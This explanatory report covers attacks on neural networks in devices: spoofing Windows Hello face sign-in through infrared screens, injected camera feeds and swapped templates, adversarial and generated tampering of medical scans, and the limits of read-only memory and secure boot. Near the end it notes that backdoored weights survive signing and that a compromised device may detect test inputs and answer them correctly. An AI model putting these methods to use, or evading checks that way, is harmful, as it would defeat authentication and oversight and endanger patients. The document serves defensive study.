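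In 2017, researchers at the German security company SySS signed in to Windows Hello with a printout. *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), a series of articles by ERNW, another German security company, attributes this to the relatively weak liveness detection in early versions of Windows 10. Microsoft later added a stricter setting called enhanced anti-spoofing.

An attacker can deceive an infrared face authentication camera by playing an infrared video of the user's face on a modified screen. An ordinary phone or laptop screen does not work because it emits visible light, so a face on it does not show up for an infrared camera. Microsoft cites this as a security benefit. In *Red Bleed*, Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) modified an ordinary liquid crystal display to show near-infrared video, for less than $400. They recorded infrared videos of 22 volunteers and played them to Windows Hello cameras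 from Dell, HP and Lenovo. The attack worked on every volunteer and all three brands.

Infrared video of a particular person is hard to obtain secretly, whereas colour video is often available from social media or a video call. Hu and colleagues therefore tried to generate infrared images of the face from colour ones. Several standard image generators failed. One left visible flaws, and another, trained only on colour images, could not produce convincing infrared ones.

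The model that worked compresses each picture into a short internal code, combines the code with an ArcFace vector of the target, and decodes the result as an infrared picture. During training, the researchers penalised differences between the codes for colour and infrared pictures of the same person. This made the model preserve the person's identity when it changed the type of light.

The researchers made 20 attempts per volunteer on the HP camera. When the training data included nine matched pairs of colour and infrared pictures of the target, 97.73% of attempts succeeded. With one pair, 61.25% succeeded. All 10 failures in the nine-pair test involved the generated face of one volunteer, a white American. The researchers suggest the cause may be their main dataset, which has only 725 subjects, almost all from Asia.

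The attacker needed the laptop itself and at least one infrared picture of its owner, so an ordinary photo was not enough. Hu and colleagues expect a larger dataset to remove the need for an infrared picture. The attack failed when they switched on enhanced anti-spoofing, which uses the colour camera as well but was off by default.

In April 2025, Microsoft changed the default behaviour of Windows Hello to require the colour camera to see a face. An infrared screen fails this test, but so does the real owner in the dark or with a shutter over the colour camera, so the fix removed some of the convenience of infrared.

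Measuring the shape of the face avoids this drawback. Apple's Face ID projects a pattern of light onto the face and calculates depth from the way the pattern bends. Hu and colleagues say that this prevents a face shown on a flat screen from fooling the system. Two cameras at different angles can also measure depth. But a mask has depth too, and Deeg's list includes a 2017 report by the company Bkav of a mask that fooled Face ID.

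### Wearing an adversarial object

An intruder can also show the camera a living face, his own, with an object on it that changes the vector. Sharif and colleagues demonstrated this in 2016 in *Accessorize to a Crime*, using patterns printed on the frames of spectacles. The calculation resembles the one for stickers on road signs. For a system that compares templates, the attacker would look for the pattern d that maximises

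cos(f((1 − m)x + md), t)

Here x is a picture of the intruder, f is the network, t is the victim's template, and m is a mask that confines the pattern to the frames. The network only has to turn the intruder's face into a vector that points in nearly the same direction as t, even if the face doesn't look like the victim's to a person.

The spectacles were important historically because they showed that a wearable object could make a network mistake one person for another. They are weaker evidence about a phone or laptop that someone might buy today. According to Hu and colleagues, attacks of this kind usually require the network's weights or training data, which makes commercial systems difficult targets, and researchers have often tested them without a liveness check. It is therefore doubtful whether the printed patterns would get past one. The infrared screen needed no knowledge of the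 network at all. (Spectacles can also serve as the trigger for a backdoor.)

### Feeding false images into the camera channel

An injection attack bypasses the lens and feeds digital images to the software as if they were the camera's output. In 2021, Omer Tsarfati of CyberArk Labs demonstrated one against Windows Hello with a USB device that identified itself as an infrared camera and sent stored pictures of the victim. Windows accepted the pictures as though a camera had just taken them.

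According to Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021), the attacker needed physical possession of the victim's computer, infrared pictures of the victim, and the custom USB device. The attack worked only if the victim had already enrolled their face. It did not require an administrator's password or any change to the network.

Liveness detection is poorly suited to catching a recording of a living person's face that an attacker feeds straight into the computer. A check may look for the edge of a sheet of paper or the texture of a screen, but the recording contains neither. The software has to establish where the picture came from, which may not be possible from the picture alone.

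Microsoft's update therefore restricted Windows Hello to trusted cameras. Windows trusts the camera that new users enrol with, while existing users had to confirm their PIN once. An optional setting blocks all external cameras for face sign-in. Biometric Update's *Biometric spoof of Windows Hello not really resolved* reported that Tsarfati accepted that the update narrowed the opportunity for attack but said exploitation was still possible.

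In the slides for his conference talk *Bypassing Windows Hello for Business and Pleasure*, Tsarfati (2021) listed three next steps for research: converting colour pictures to infrared, manipulating the biometric database, and fuzzing (feeding a program malformed inputs to find flaws). Other researchers demonstrated the first two in 2025. Tsarfati also advised against basing authentication on something public. People show their faces in public and cannot replace them after a leak, so a system that relies on a face has to verify more than its appearance.

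### Replacing the template

ERNW studied the business version of Windows Hello for the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. In this version, a face match unlocks the laptop and also releases a cryptographic key. The laptop signs a message with the key, and the company's server accepts the signature as proof of the user's identity. The server never receives the face image or the similarity score, so it cannot check whether the laptop compared the right face with the right template.

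The laptop keeps its templates in a database file. Each record links an encrypted template to a user's identity number, and an encrypted header contains the key for the templates and a checksum meant to reveal any change to the file. The header's encryption is weak because Windows has to open the database before anyone has signed in, so it cannot use a secret that only the user knows. ERNW explains that all the information needed to derive the key is on the computer. Someone with administrator rights can therefore decrypt the header, alter the records and store a matching new checksum.

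In July 2025, ERNW published an attack called Face Swap, which exchanged the identity numbers of two people enrolled on the same laptop. A local administrator's face then opened another employee's company account, and that employee's face opened the administrator's. In August, ERNW described a second attack, Faceplant, in which the attacker enrols on any Windows machine, extracts the resulting template and puts it in the victim's record on the target machine. The attacker can then sign in to the company network as the victim, using only his own face.

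Both attacks require administrator rights on the victim's computer, and Face Swap also requires the attacker to have enrolled on it. TechSpot's *New Faceplant attack exposes serious flaw in Windows Hello* reports that Microsoft stressed this condition in its response and pointed to Enhanced Sign-in Security, an optional protection. ERNW had not expected a fix, because Microsoft had left similar problems unresolved.

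Microsoft's objection has some force, since an administrator can already do a great deal of damage on a machine. But the attacker also gains the ability to act as a colleague on the company's servers, which the right to manage one laptop should not include. At the DEF CON conference in 2024, Dirk-jan Mollema and Ceri Coburn showed another way to do this that doesn't rely on the template. A local administrator could decrypt the data guarding an enrolled user's sign-in key and use the key without showing any face.

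Many Windows computers contain a TPM, a security chip that stores keys, but ERNW says that using it to protect the templates would add little security. Windows has to be able to use the chip's key without a secret from the user, so an attacker who controls Windows could use it too. A PIN avoids this because the user supplies part of the secret each time. A face cannot easily supply a secret, because each picture gives a slightly different vector and a cryptographic key has to be exactly the same each time. Researchers are trying to solve this with "biometric cryptosystems", but ERNW says that adopting them would require a massive redesign of Windows Hello.

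The researchers recommended that organisations without Enhanced Sign-in Security consider going back to PINs. But when the SANS Internet Storm Center discussed the BSI's findings in July 2026, it mentioned that a person can lose a PIN without noticing, whereas an attacker has to steal the device to use the face sign-in.

Enhanced Sign-in Security addresses this problem by separating the face-matching software from the rest of Windows. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security*, a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, reserves memory that ordinary Windows programs cannot access. The camera writes its pictures directly into this memory, and the matching software runs there. The templates are still stored on disk, but they are encrypted, and only the isolated software has the key. Microsoft says the feature also blocks the 2021 attack that used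 a false USB camera.

The protection needs suitable cameras, chips and firmware. It does not support external cameras, but users can switch it off to sign in with one. Microsoft enables it by default on all Copilot+ PCs, a recent class of Windows computers, but many company machines lack the hardware or have it turned off, according to TechSpot.

STAR Labs' *Windows Hello* (2026) lists another tampering flaw, which a local attacker could exploit without prior privileges. An official fix is available, and the listing records no known exploitation. In July 2026, the BSI published the full 170-page analysis of Windows Hello for Business. According to ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business full report has been released* (2026), the report's annex documents some interfaces because Microsoft's own documentation does not.

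### Why a fixed network does not fix the decision

Leaving the liveness check aside, a device accepts a face if

cos(f(x), t) ≥ τ

The network f can be kept in read-only memory, but the template t must be writable because the owner enrols after buying the device, may enrol again with glasses or after a change in appearance, and eventually passes the device on to someone else. The picture x is new at every attempt, and in Windows Hello the threshold τ also varies with the number of people enrolled.

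Suppose the network maps an intruder's face to the vector (−3, 4) and the owner's template is (3, 4). The similarity is 0.28, and the device rejects the intruder. If the intruder replaces the template with (−3, 4), the similarity rises to 1, and the device accepts. The network computes the same correct vector both times, so testing its accuracy or comparing its weights with the developer's original would not reveal the attack. Clean training data would not prevent it either, because the template is not part of that data.

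Locking the template after the first enrolment would prevent an attacker from replacing it, but would also block legitimate changes. A more practical approach is to let only a protected program change the template, after it verifies who is requesting the change. The security of the authentication decision then depends on that program and on the enrolment procedure, including any PIN or password that lets a person enrol a new face.

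### When the verifier does not control the camera

Someone who wants to unlock a stolen phone has to deal with the camera, wiring and software that its manufacturer chose. A remote identity check gives an attacker more freedom. When a bank opens an account online, it receives pictures from the applicant's own phone or computer. If the applicant is the attacker, they don't need to steal or break into a device.

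Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, divide remote identity validation into three parts. The service examines an identity document, compares the applicant's selfie with the photo on the document, and tests whether the selfie shows a living person. The document photo takes the place of the template, so an attacker can try to forge that photo as well as the face.

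Injection is also easier here, because it can be done in software. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes programs that present themselves to the computer as a camera. In the simpler version, the impostor plays ready-made pictures or videos of the victim. In the other, a real camera films the impostor and a program swaps in the victim's face live. Active liveness checks tell the applicant to blink or turn their head. An impostor using a live face swap can follow an unexpected instruction of this kind, which a recording cannot do.

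The paper reports that its method effectively detects injection through virtual camera software. Any method that relies on information from the applicant's device must also account for applicants who falsify it. A phone manufacturer can at least build a protected path between the camera and the matching software, as Microsoft has done for some laptops, but an attacker who can electrically disturb the link may still interfere with the picture.

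### What the liveness tests measure

A liveness check has its own threshold and can either accept a false face or reject a genuine one. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing these checks, defines a separate rate for each error. It covers attacks made in front of the sensor, so a good result is little evidence that a check can detect injected video. CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification from 2024, covers detecting injection attacks.

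Howard and colleagues measured how often commercial checks reject genuine people. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers photographed themselves with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. The researchers ran the pictures through nine passive checks from different companies, which analyse a picture without asking the person to do anything. The companies had configured them to reject 1% of genuine people. To meet the researchers' benchmark, a product had to reject fewer than 3% of genuine people on each phone.

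In office lighting, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine products met the benchmark. Only four did when an app took the pictures automatically, which is closer to how people use such services at home, and only one did in low light. The worst result came from a product that rejected 66% of genuine iPhone pictures in low light but none in office light, though it rejected only 4% in low light on the Samsung phone. A statistical model fitted to all the results predicts that a product with an error rate of 1.4% in office light would have a rate of 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light.

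The study did not measure how many false faces the products caught. Its results still matter for security, because a company that loses genuine customers to the check has a reason to loosen it. Earlier government tests did not examine the same conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated commercial passive checks in 2023 but did not study the effects of lighting or automatic capture, and a 2024 Department of Homeland Security test used only well-lit pictures taken under staff supervision.

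Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, surveyed age checks on 154 adult websites in four European countries and tested ways around them, such as injected media. They found most methods largely ineffective in practice, including facial age estimation and checks that combine an identity document with a selfie. Estimating age does not require recognising a particular person, so the failure of age estimation does not show that a bank's identity check would also fail. But document-and-selfie checks use the same basic method as a bank's identity check, and the person being checked controls the camera.

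## How can a diagnostic network be made to give a wrong result?

An attacker can cause a wrong diagnosis by changing the scan, without tampering with the network. Hospitals keep scans for years, send them between computers and let many members of staff open them. This gives an attacker more time and more places to change the image than in face authentication, where a phone no longer needs the picture once it has checked it.

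### Where diagnostic networks run

Eye screening was the first field in which a network replaced the doctor at the point of care. The network checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018, and its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a newer system, AEYE-DS, on over 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology* describes screening software combined with portable retinal cameras and smartphones.

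Imaging Technology News' *GE HealthCare, DeepHealth Expand Relationship in X-ray Imaging* (2026) reports that GE HealthCare now distributes thyroid software for its LOGIQ ultrasound systems and is exploring AI that runs on X-ray machines. Heart monitors use networks to classify electrocardiograms, and *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* examines ways to make these networks harder to fool.

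"Point of care" describes where the patient gets the result. The camera may still send the picture to a server for analysis, so not every point-of-care product is an edge system.

### Who would gain from a false diagnosis

The best-known early argument about why someone would attack a diagnostic network concerned billing, and the attackers it described would be ordinary users of the system. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, a 2018 preprint by Finlayson and colleagues, pointed out that American healthcare involves vast sums and that fraud is already widespread. Some providers practise "upcoding", which means choosing billing codes that bring in more money. If an insurer let a network decide whether an image justified a treatment, the provider who submitted the image would have both a reason and the opportunity to alter it. Drug companies could face a similar temptation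 if networks judged the results of clinical trials.

*Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* summarises the technical argument. Experts often disagree about borderline images, which makes manipulation hard to prove. Medical images are also highly standardised, so an attacker does not have to allow for changes of angle and light, as they would with a road sign. And because many medical systems share the same basic network design, an attack on one may work on others. Finlayson and colleagues described incentives and opportunities for such fraud but reported no cases of it.

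*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes other motives for altering medical scans. An extortionist could alter a few scans and demand payment for revealing which ones. A patient could add an injury to his own scan to claim insurance, and a political opponent could make a candidate believe she had cancer. Insiders already have much of the access required. The paper cites a 2018 Verizon report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on healthcare to internal threats.

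### Small changes to medical images

The calculation that finds a misleading pattern for a stop sign also works on an X-ray. A common version, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the pixels in many small steps and keeps the total change within a set limit. In *SafeMed-R1* (2025), medical models that answer questions about images did well on unaltered images, but this attack reduced their accuracy to about 25%. Models also trained on attacked images stayed much more accurate. An attacker may not need a new calculation for each patient, because *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a single fixed pattern that causes errors on many tissue images and in several models.

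Limiting pixel changes does not guarantee a realistic X-ray, because the added noise may not look like anything a scanner would produce. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, therefore used an image generator. The generator compresses the X-ray into a short code, adds some noise to the code and reconstructs the picture, guided by a text description. One word in the description is a list of numbers, which the researchers adjusted until the classifier gave a wrong answer. They did not change the generator or the classifier.

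They measured the damage with AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to a randomly chosen image without it. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Classifier | One disease, original | One disease, altered | 15 diseases, original | 15 diseases, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
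| ResNet | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

A single clinician compared the images and kept the same interpretation in 95.9% of the single-disease cases but only 73.8% of the others. In about a quarter of those other cases, the alteration seems to have changed the visible signs of disease, so a change in the classifier's answer was not necessarily a mistake.

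Compressing or slightly blurring the altered images raised EfficientNet's score on the 15 diseases from 0.44 to at most 0.46. Adding altered images to the training set raised it to 0.54, still far below the original 0.80. The contrast with *SafeMed-R1* suggests that robust training is less effective against realistic changes than against pixel noise, though the two studies tested different models. Pal and colleagues had full access to the classifiers and did not test whether the altered images would also cause errors in a classifier they had not seen.

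In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used four public networks to calculate changes to medical images, then showed the altered images to six other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. They changed only the background, not the part a doctor would examine. In one example, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour described the altered scan as completely normal.

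The main results are scores that combine how much the attack harmed the answer, as judged by another AI model, with how similar the two pictures are. The attack scored 0.67 on the open model InternVL, 0.41 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.34 on MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained to reason. These scores are not success rates, but they suggest that models that reason before answering are harder to mislead. In a simpler test with 100 chest X-rays, the attack made one specialised medical model choose a wrong class more than 90% of the time.

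### The CT tampering experiment

Mirsky and colleagues instead changed the disease that the scan showed. A CT scanner combines many X-ray measurements into a three-dimensional image. The scanner's workstation sends the image to a central archive, called a PACS, from which radiologists retrieve it. With a hospital's permission, the researchers hid a small computer on the connection between the workstation and the archive. They scanned a medical dummy and confirmed that they could intercept and manipulate the images on the way. The hospital's system sent the scan twice, both times unencrypted, although one of the connections was supposed to be encrypted.

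The software for altering scans consisted of two generative adversarial networks. Each has a generator that produces false images and a second part that tries to tell them from real ones, and the two improve by competing. The researchers cut a small cube out of a lung scan, blanked its centre and had one of the generators fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. The generator trained on cancerous nodules added signs of cancer, and the one trained on tiny benign nodules removed them.

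Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then examined 100 scans from a public collection. No real patient's diagnosis was at stake. They read the first 80 without knowing about the manipulation. Cancer had been added to 30 of these scans and removed from another 30. According to the paper's summary, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added nodules and called 94% of those with removed nodules healthy. The paper's table of results by patient gives 90% for removals (81 of 90 readings). The radiologists thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

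After learning about the attack, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the added cancers and 87% of the removed ones in the last 20 scans, though each percentage comes from only 15 readings. A prize-winning cancer detection network did no better than the radiologists in the first trial. It reported cancer in all 30 patients with added nodules and missed it in 26 of the 30 with removed nodules, although the paper's summary says that the network misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered.

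In this attack, unlike one that uses pixel noise, the network's output was correct for the scan it received, but the scan no longer matched the patient. Making the network more robust would not help, and neither would a second opinion based on the same scan.

### Forged images since 2019

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to mammograms. The diagnostic software classified 363 images correctly, but got 251 of them (69.1%) wrong after the researchers altered them. Removing signs of cancer changed the diagnosis in 42 of 44 images, and adding them did so in 209 of 319. Five breast radiologists each spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered images. After training on pairs of real and altered images, two of them improved, two stayed about the same and the least experienced got worse.

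Those forgers had to train their own image generators. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, asked two general-purpose models, from OpenAI and Google, to draw diseases described in real radiology reports. Four radiologists, who knew they were looking for fakes, identified 45% of them, but only 34% when the model had a real X-ray of a healthy person to work from. They also mistook 7.6% of the genuine X-rays for fakes. If one X-ray in 10,000 were forged, they would raise about 760 false alarms for every forgery at that rate.

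People are better at spotting fake scans when they suspect them, but they usually don't at work. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays. Only 41% of the radiologists mentioned AI when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual about a set that included images made by ChatGPT. Once they knew the set contained fakes, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average. Mickael Tordjman, who led the study, warned that someone could use a fabricated fracture in a lawsuit. Both studies tested whether radiologists could recognise a wholly generated image, which is easier to notice in some ways than a small change to a patient's own scan.

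### The data around the model

The network can be stored in read-only memory, but the scanner must be able to record new scans, and staff must be able to add reports to the archive, correct errors and attach scans to the right person. If an attacker changes the identity on a scan, the result can go to the wrong patient even when the network analyses the scan correctly.

Newer models read text alongside the image. In *Aloe-Vision* (2026), misleading captions significantly reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.2 on medical images. A false note in the patient's record could have a similar effect on a system that uses the record as context.

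Calibration settings convert raw measurements into physical quantities, and technicians must be able to adjust them as a machine ages. Scan files also record the distance between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a lung nodule is 14 pixels wide and the true spacing is 0.7 mm, so the nodule is 9.8 mm across. If someone changes the recorded spacing to 0.5 mm, the software calculates a width of 7 mm. Mirsky and colleagues note that most nodules under 8 mm are benign, so the false spacing could make a suspicious nodule look harmless without any change to the pixels. This example is hypothetical, and no known attack has used this method.

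### Would a clinician notice?

The usual safeguard against these attacks is that a doctor also looks at the image. In principle, this works well against pixel noise if the doctor forms an independent opinion. Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert may easily catch such attacks, because the software's answer does not match what the image visibly shows. In the study by Pal and colleagues, the clinician usually saw no change in the disease.

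The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI product was simulated, so the exact figures may not apply to a real clinic. The way the experiment built trust is realistic, though, because an attacker would probably target a product that had usually been right.

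A wrong AI estimate can affect a patient's care even when the doctor reads the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors classified some breast images correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, but in 19.4% of these cases they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports similar deference in chest radiography, even after clinicians had heard that the system was unreliable. It found no comparable experiment on live ultrasound.

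*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who worked after an AI first reader with those who worked after a human one. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was AI. The second readers may have been less willing to overrule a colleague than a machine. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the software raised more false alarms.

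Clinician review is therefore a useful but unreliable safeguard against a misleading answer. It probably works better if doctors record their own reading before they see the software's. It offers much less protection against a forged scan, because the doctor and the network see the same false evidence. An earlier scan, a blood test or a biopsy may reveal the forgery if someone has a reason to check.

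Some devices give results that nobody reviews at the time. One of them, IDx-DR, detected 87.2% of diabetic retinopathy cases in its main trial and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease. An eye specialist can correct a false alarm caused by an attack, but if an attack hides the disease, nobody may look at the eye again until the next screening. Few people face this risk so far. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* reports that even the most widely used medical AI devices reach fewer than 1% of the patients who could benefit. The approach may spread, since *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers whether Britain could let AI report normal chest X-rays without a human.

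### Signed images, separate networks and unusual inputs

A digital signature is the most direct defence against changes to an image after the scan. The scanner calculates a short fingerprint of the image and signs it with a secret key. Before analysing the image, the diagnostic software recalculates the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. Changing even one pixel gives a different fingerprint, and an attacker without the key cannot sign the new one. If the signature also covers the patient's identity and the scale, it protects them too.

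DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supports digital signatures. Mirsky and colleagues found that some suppliers offered them, but they had not seen a hospital use them. In 2026, RSNA still listed signing images at capture as a recommendation. A signature cannot reveal tampering that happens inside the scanner before signing, and it gives no protection if the viewing software does not check it.

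Encryption would have made the hidden computer in the CT experiment much less useful. The hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that encrypting traffic inside the archive network was "not common practice". Some older equipment did not support encryption. Separating the imaging network from the rest of the hospital gives an attacker fewer computers from which to reach it, but doctors elsewhere in the building need the scans, so the separation is rarely complete. Separation also does little against insiders or infected discs and USB drives.

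Running the diagnostic network inside the scanner could help, because it would analyse the image before the image crossed the hospital's computer network. An attacker could still alter the radiologist's copy later, but that copy would then disagree with the software's result.

Software can also look for signs of manipulation in the image. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that medical images need smaller changes than ordinary photographs to mislead a network, but that these changes are easier to detect automatically. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes M3DSynth, a collection of 8,577 lung CT images with forged anatomy. Detectors trained on it could locate the altered regions and worked to some extent on images that differed from their training data. The review warns that detectors with nearly perfect laboratory results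 may do worse on images from new generators or other hospitals' scanners, or on compressed files.

Watermarks, hidden signals that tampering destroys, are a less attractive option for diagnosis because they alter the image. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* shows that a watermark can cause a diagnostic network to make mistakes.

### What has happened in hospitals

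The attacks on diagnostic networks described above are all experiments, and no criminal case appears to be publicly documented. Ransomware is common in healthcare. It encrypts a hospital's files or blocks its computers until the hospital pays, which can delay a diagnosis without falsifying it. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks on American healthcare organisations in 2025, more than in any other critical sector. In the European Union, healthcare providers had at least 289 cybersecurity incidents in 2024, and ransomware accounted for an estimated 71% of those that disrupted patient care.

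These figures show that criminals often get into hospital networks, and some could presumably have reached the image archive, but they do not show that anyone altered a scan. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, says there are no published data on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. Hospitals find out about ransomware because the attacker demands money, but staff could easily mistake the result of a forged scan for an ordinary misdiagnosis.

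## What does read-only memory protect, and what does it leave exposed?

Read-only memory defends against attackers who want to replace the stored network or edit its weights. It does not stop the attacks on signs, faces and scans described so far, because they leave the stored network unchanged. Engineers call several different kinds of storage "read-only", and how well the defence works depends on which kind is used.

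### Who can still change the memory

Mask ROM stores bits in the chip's physical structure. The manufacturer encodes them in just one of the chip's layers because changing a chip's layout is very expensive, according to IOActive's *Bits to Binary to Bootloader to Glitch* (2024). The same article describes mask ROM as far more reliable than flash, which stores bits as electrical charge.

One-time-programmable memory leaves the factory blank. Writing a bit permanently alters a fuse or similar element, so the bit can go from 0 to 1 but never back. This memory is usually small and holds keys and settings, not a whole network.

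Write-protected flash is rewritable flash with a lock. The lock may be a software setting, a setting that lasts until the next restart, a pin on the chip or a permanent block on writing. A read-only partition is an area of ordinary storage that the operating system will not write to, although the hardware would accept new data.

| Storage | Who can still change the contents | How |
|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | nobody, once the chip exists | only by replacing the chip |
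| One-time-programmable memory | anyone with write access, in one direction | by writing bits that are still blank and unlocked |
| Write-protected flash | whoever controls the lock, or holds the device | by releasing the lock or replacing the flash chip |
| Read-only partition | an administrator, or malware with the same rights | by changing the operating system's setting |

Malware in full control of the operating system (profile A2) cannot overwrite a model in mask ROM, but it can overwrite one in a read-only partition. A threat model that assumes only "read-only memory" does not specify which of the two is used.

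### Secure boot and hash checks

A manufacturer that wants to update its models needs rewritable storage. It can still get much of the benefit of ROM by checking the flash every time the device starts.

The check uses a cryptographic hash, the same kind of short fingerprint that protects a signed medical image. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

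The checking has to begin with something an attacker cannot rewrite. Typically, the first program to run is in mask ROM, and the manufacturer's public key, or a hash of it, is in one-time-programmable memory. The ROM program verifies the signature on the next program, which is in flash, before running it. Each program verifies the next in the same way, up to the one that loads the model. That program hashes the model and compares the result with a value the manufacturer has signed. If the two differ, the device does not use the model.

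An attacker who can write to the flash can still damage the model and stop the device from working. Secure boot prevents the attacker from making the device run an altered model, but only if it checks the weights as well as the programs. The device also has to reject old releases, because the signature on a version with a known flaw remains valid. Oesch and colleagues therefore list rollback protection together with secure boot. A flawed implementation can also defeat these checks. They cite Starbleed, an attack that broke both the encryption and the authenticity check for the configuration files of two families of reconfigurable chips.

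If a device checks the file in flash and then reads it again to load it, an attacker who controls the connection to the flash could supply the genuine file for the check and an altered one for loading. The device avoids this by loading the file first and then hashing the loaded copy.

Such a check adds little to the loading time if the chip can calculate the hash as fast as the data arrive, because the device has to read the weights anyway. A network with 25.6 million weights, about the size of the widely used image classifier ResNet-50, occupies 25.6 MB at 8 bits per weight. Reading it from flash at 200 MB per second takes about 0.13 seconds (25.6/200).

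After those 0.13 seconds, the check gives no protection. If a bit flips in DRAM a minute later, the file in flash still has the right hash, and the device uses the altered weights until it next loads the model.

### What the guarantee covers

Mask ROM, or flash with a sound start-up check, guarantees that the stored copy of the model stays as the manufacturer released it and that a restart reloads that copy. Neither protects against flaws already in the model at release. If someone adds a backdoor before then, the manufacturer signs the backdoored weights, their hash is correct, and every restart reloads the backdoor.

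Oesch and colleagues point out that, on devices in general, an approved model may itself be malicious, and that even a trustworthy hash shows only which model was stored when the hash was taken. It does not prove that a later inference used that model. They suggest sending devices occasional test inputs with known answers. This can expose some tampering, but no finite set of tests can rule out an untried trigger, and an attacker may program a compromised device to recognise the tests and answer them correctly.

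### Weights built into the chip

A device that never copies its weights into working memory has no rewritable copy to protect. Chip designers have pursued this mainly to save energy, because fetching a number from DRAM can take hundreds of times as much energy as calculating with it.

*BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a chip design that calculates right beside the read-only cells holding the weights. It runs language models whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1, so the circuit only subtracts an input, skips it or adds it. Each transistor holds two weights. In simulations based on the finished circuit layout, the chip performed 20.8 trillion operations per second per watt and stored about ten times as many bits per square millimetre as earlier digital designs of this type.

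Size is still a problem. For a language model with about a billion weights, the researchers estimate that the main circuit would take up 16.71 square centimetres and temporary data another 10.24, even with a more advanced manufacturing process. Together they would fill a square more than 5 cm across. Image classifiers can be much smaller. The paper cites an earlier design that fitted all the weights of the image classifier ResNet-56 into 12 square millimetres.

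BitROM also includes small adapters, which add about 0.3% more weights and tune the fixed model to a new task. These adapters must stay writable, so an attacker who gains write access to them can influence the results without changing the ROM.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes building each weight into the circuit's wiring. An ordinary multiplier must handle any two numbers, but a circuit that only multiplies by 0.375 can add a quarter of the input to an eighth of it. Dividing a binary number by four or eight only requires connecting its wires two or three places along. Li estimates that this circuit needs 16 logic gates, compared with 250 for an ordinary multiplier, and a weight of zero needs no circuit.

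Li calculated that the chip would use about a fiftieth of the energy per operation of a graphics processor, or a tenth to a fifteenth for the whole system once the host computer is included. A practical test on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a designer can reconfigure, was less favourable. One hardwired neuron with 64 inputs needed 45% less logic than the general version. But a complete small network, with 16,384 multiplications, needed 321% of the FPGA's logic and so did not fit, whereas the conventional version used 21%. Li takes this as evidence that the design needs custom chips, but it could equally mean that the savings for one neuron do not carry over to a network. Li did not test how accurate a language model would be on the chip.

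Neither study involved manufacturing a chip. A layout simulation like the one for BitROM accounts for the actual wiring but not for manufacturing defects. Most of Li's figures come from a simpler analytical model that also makes assumptions about the wiring. If the wiring took up more room than Li assumed, a chip set for a model with seven billion weights would need more than twice the area.

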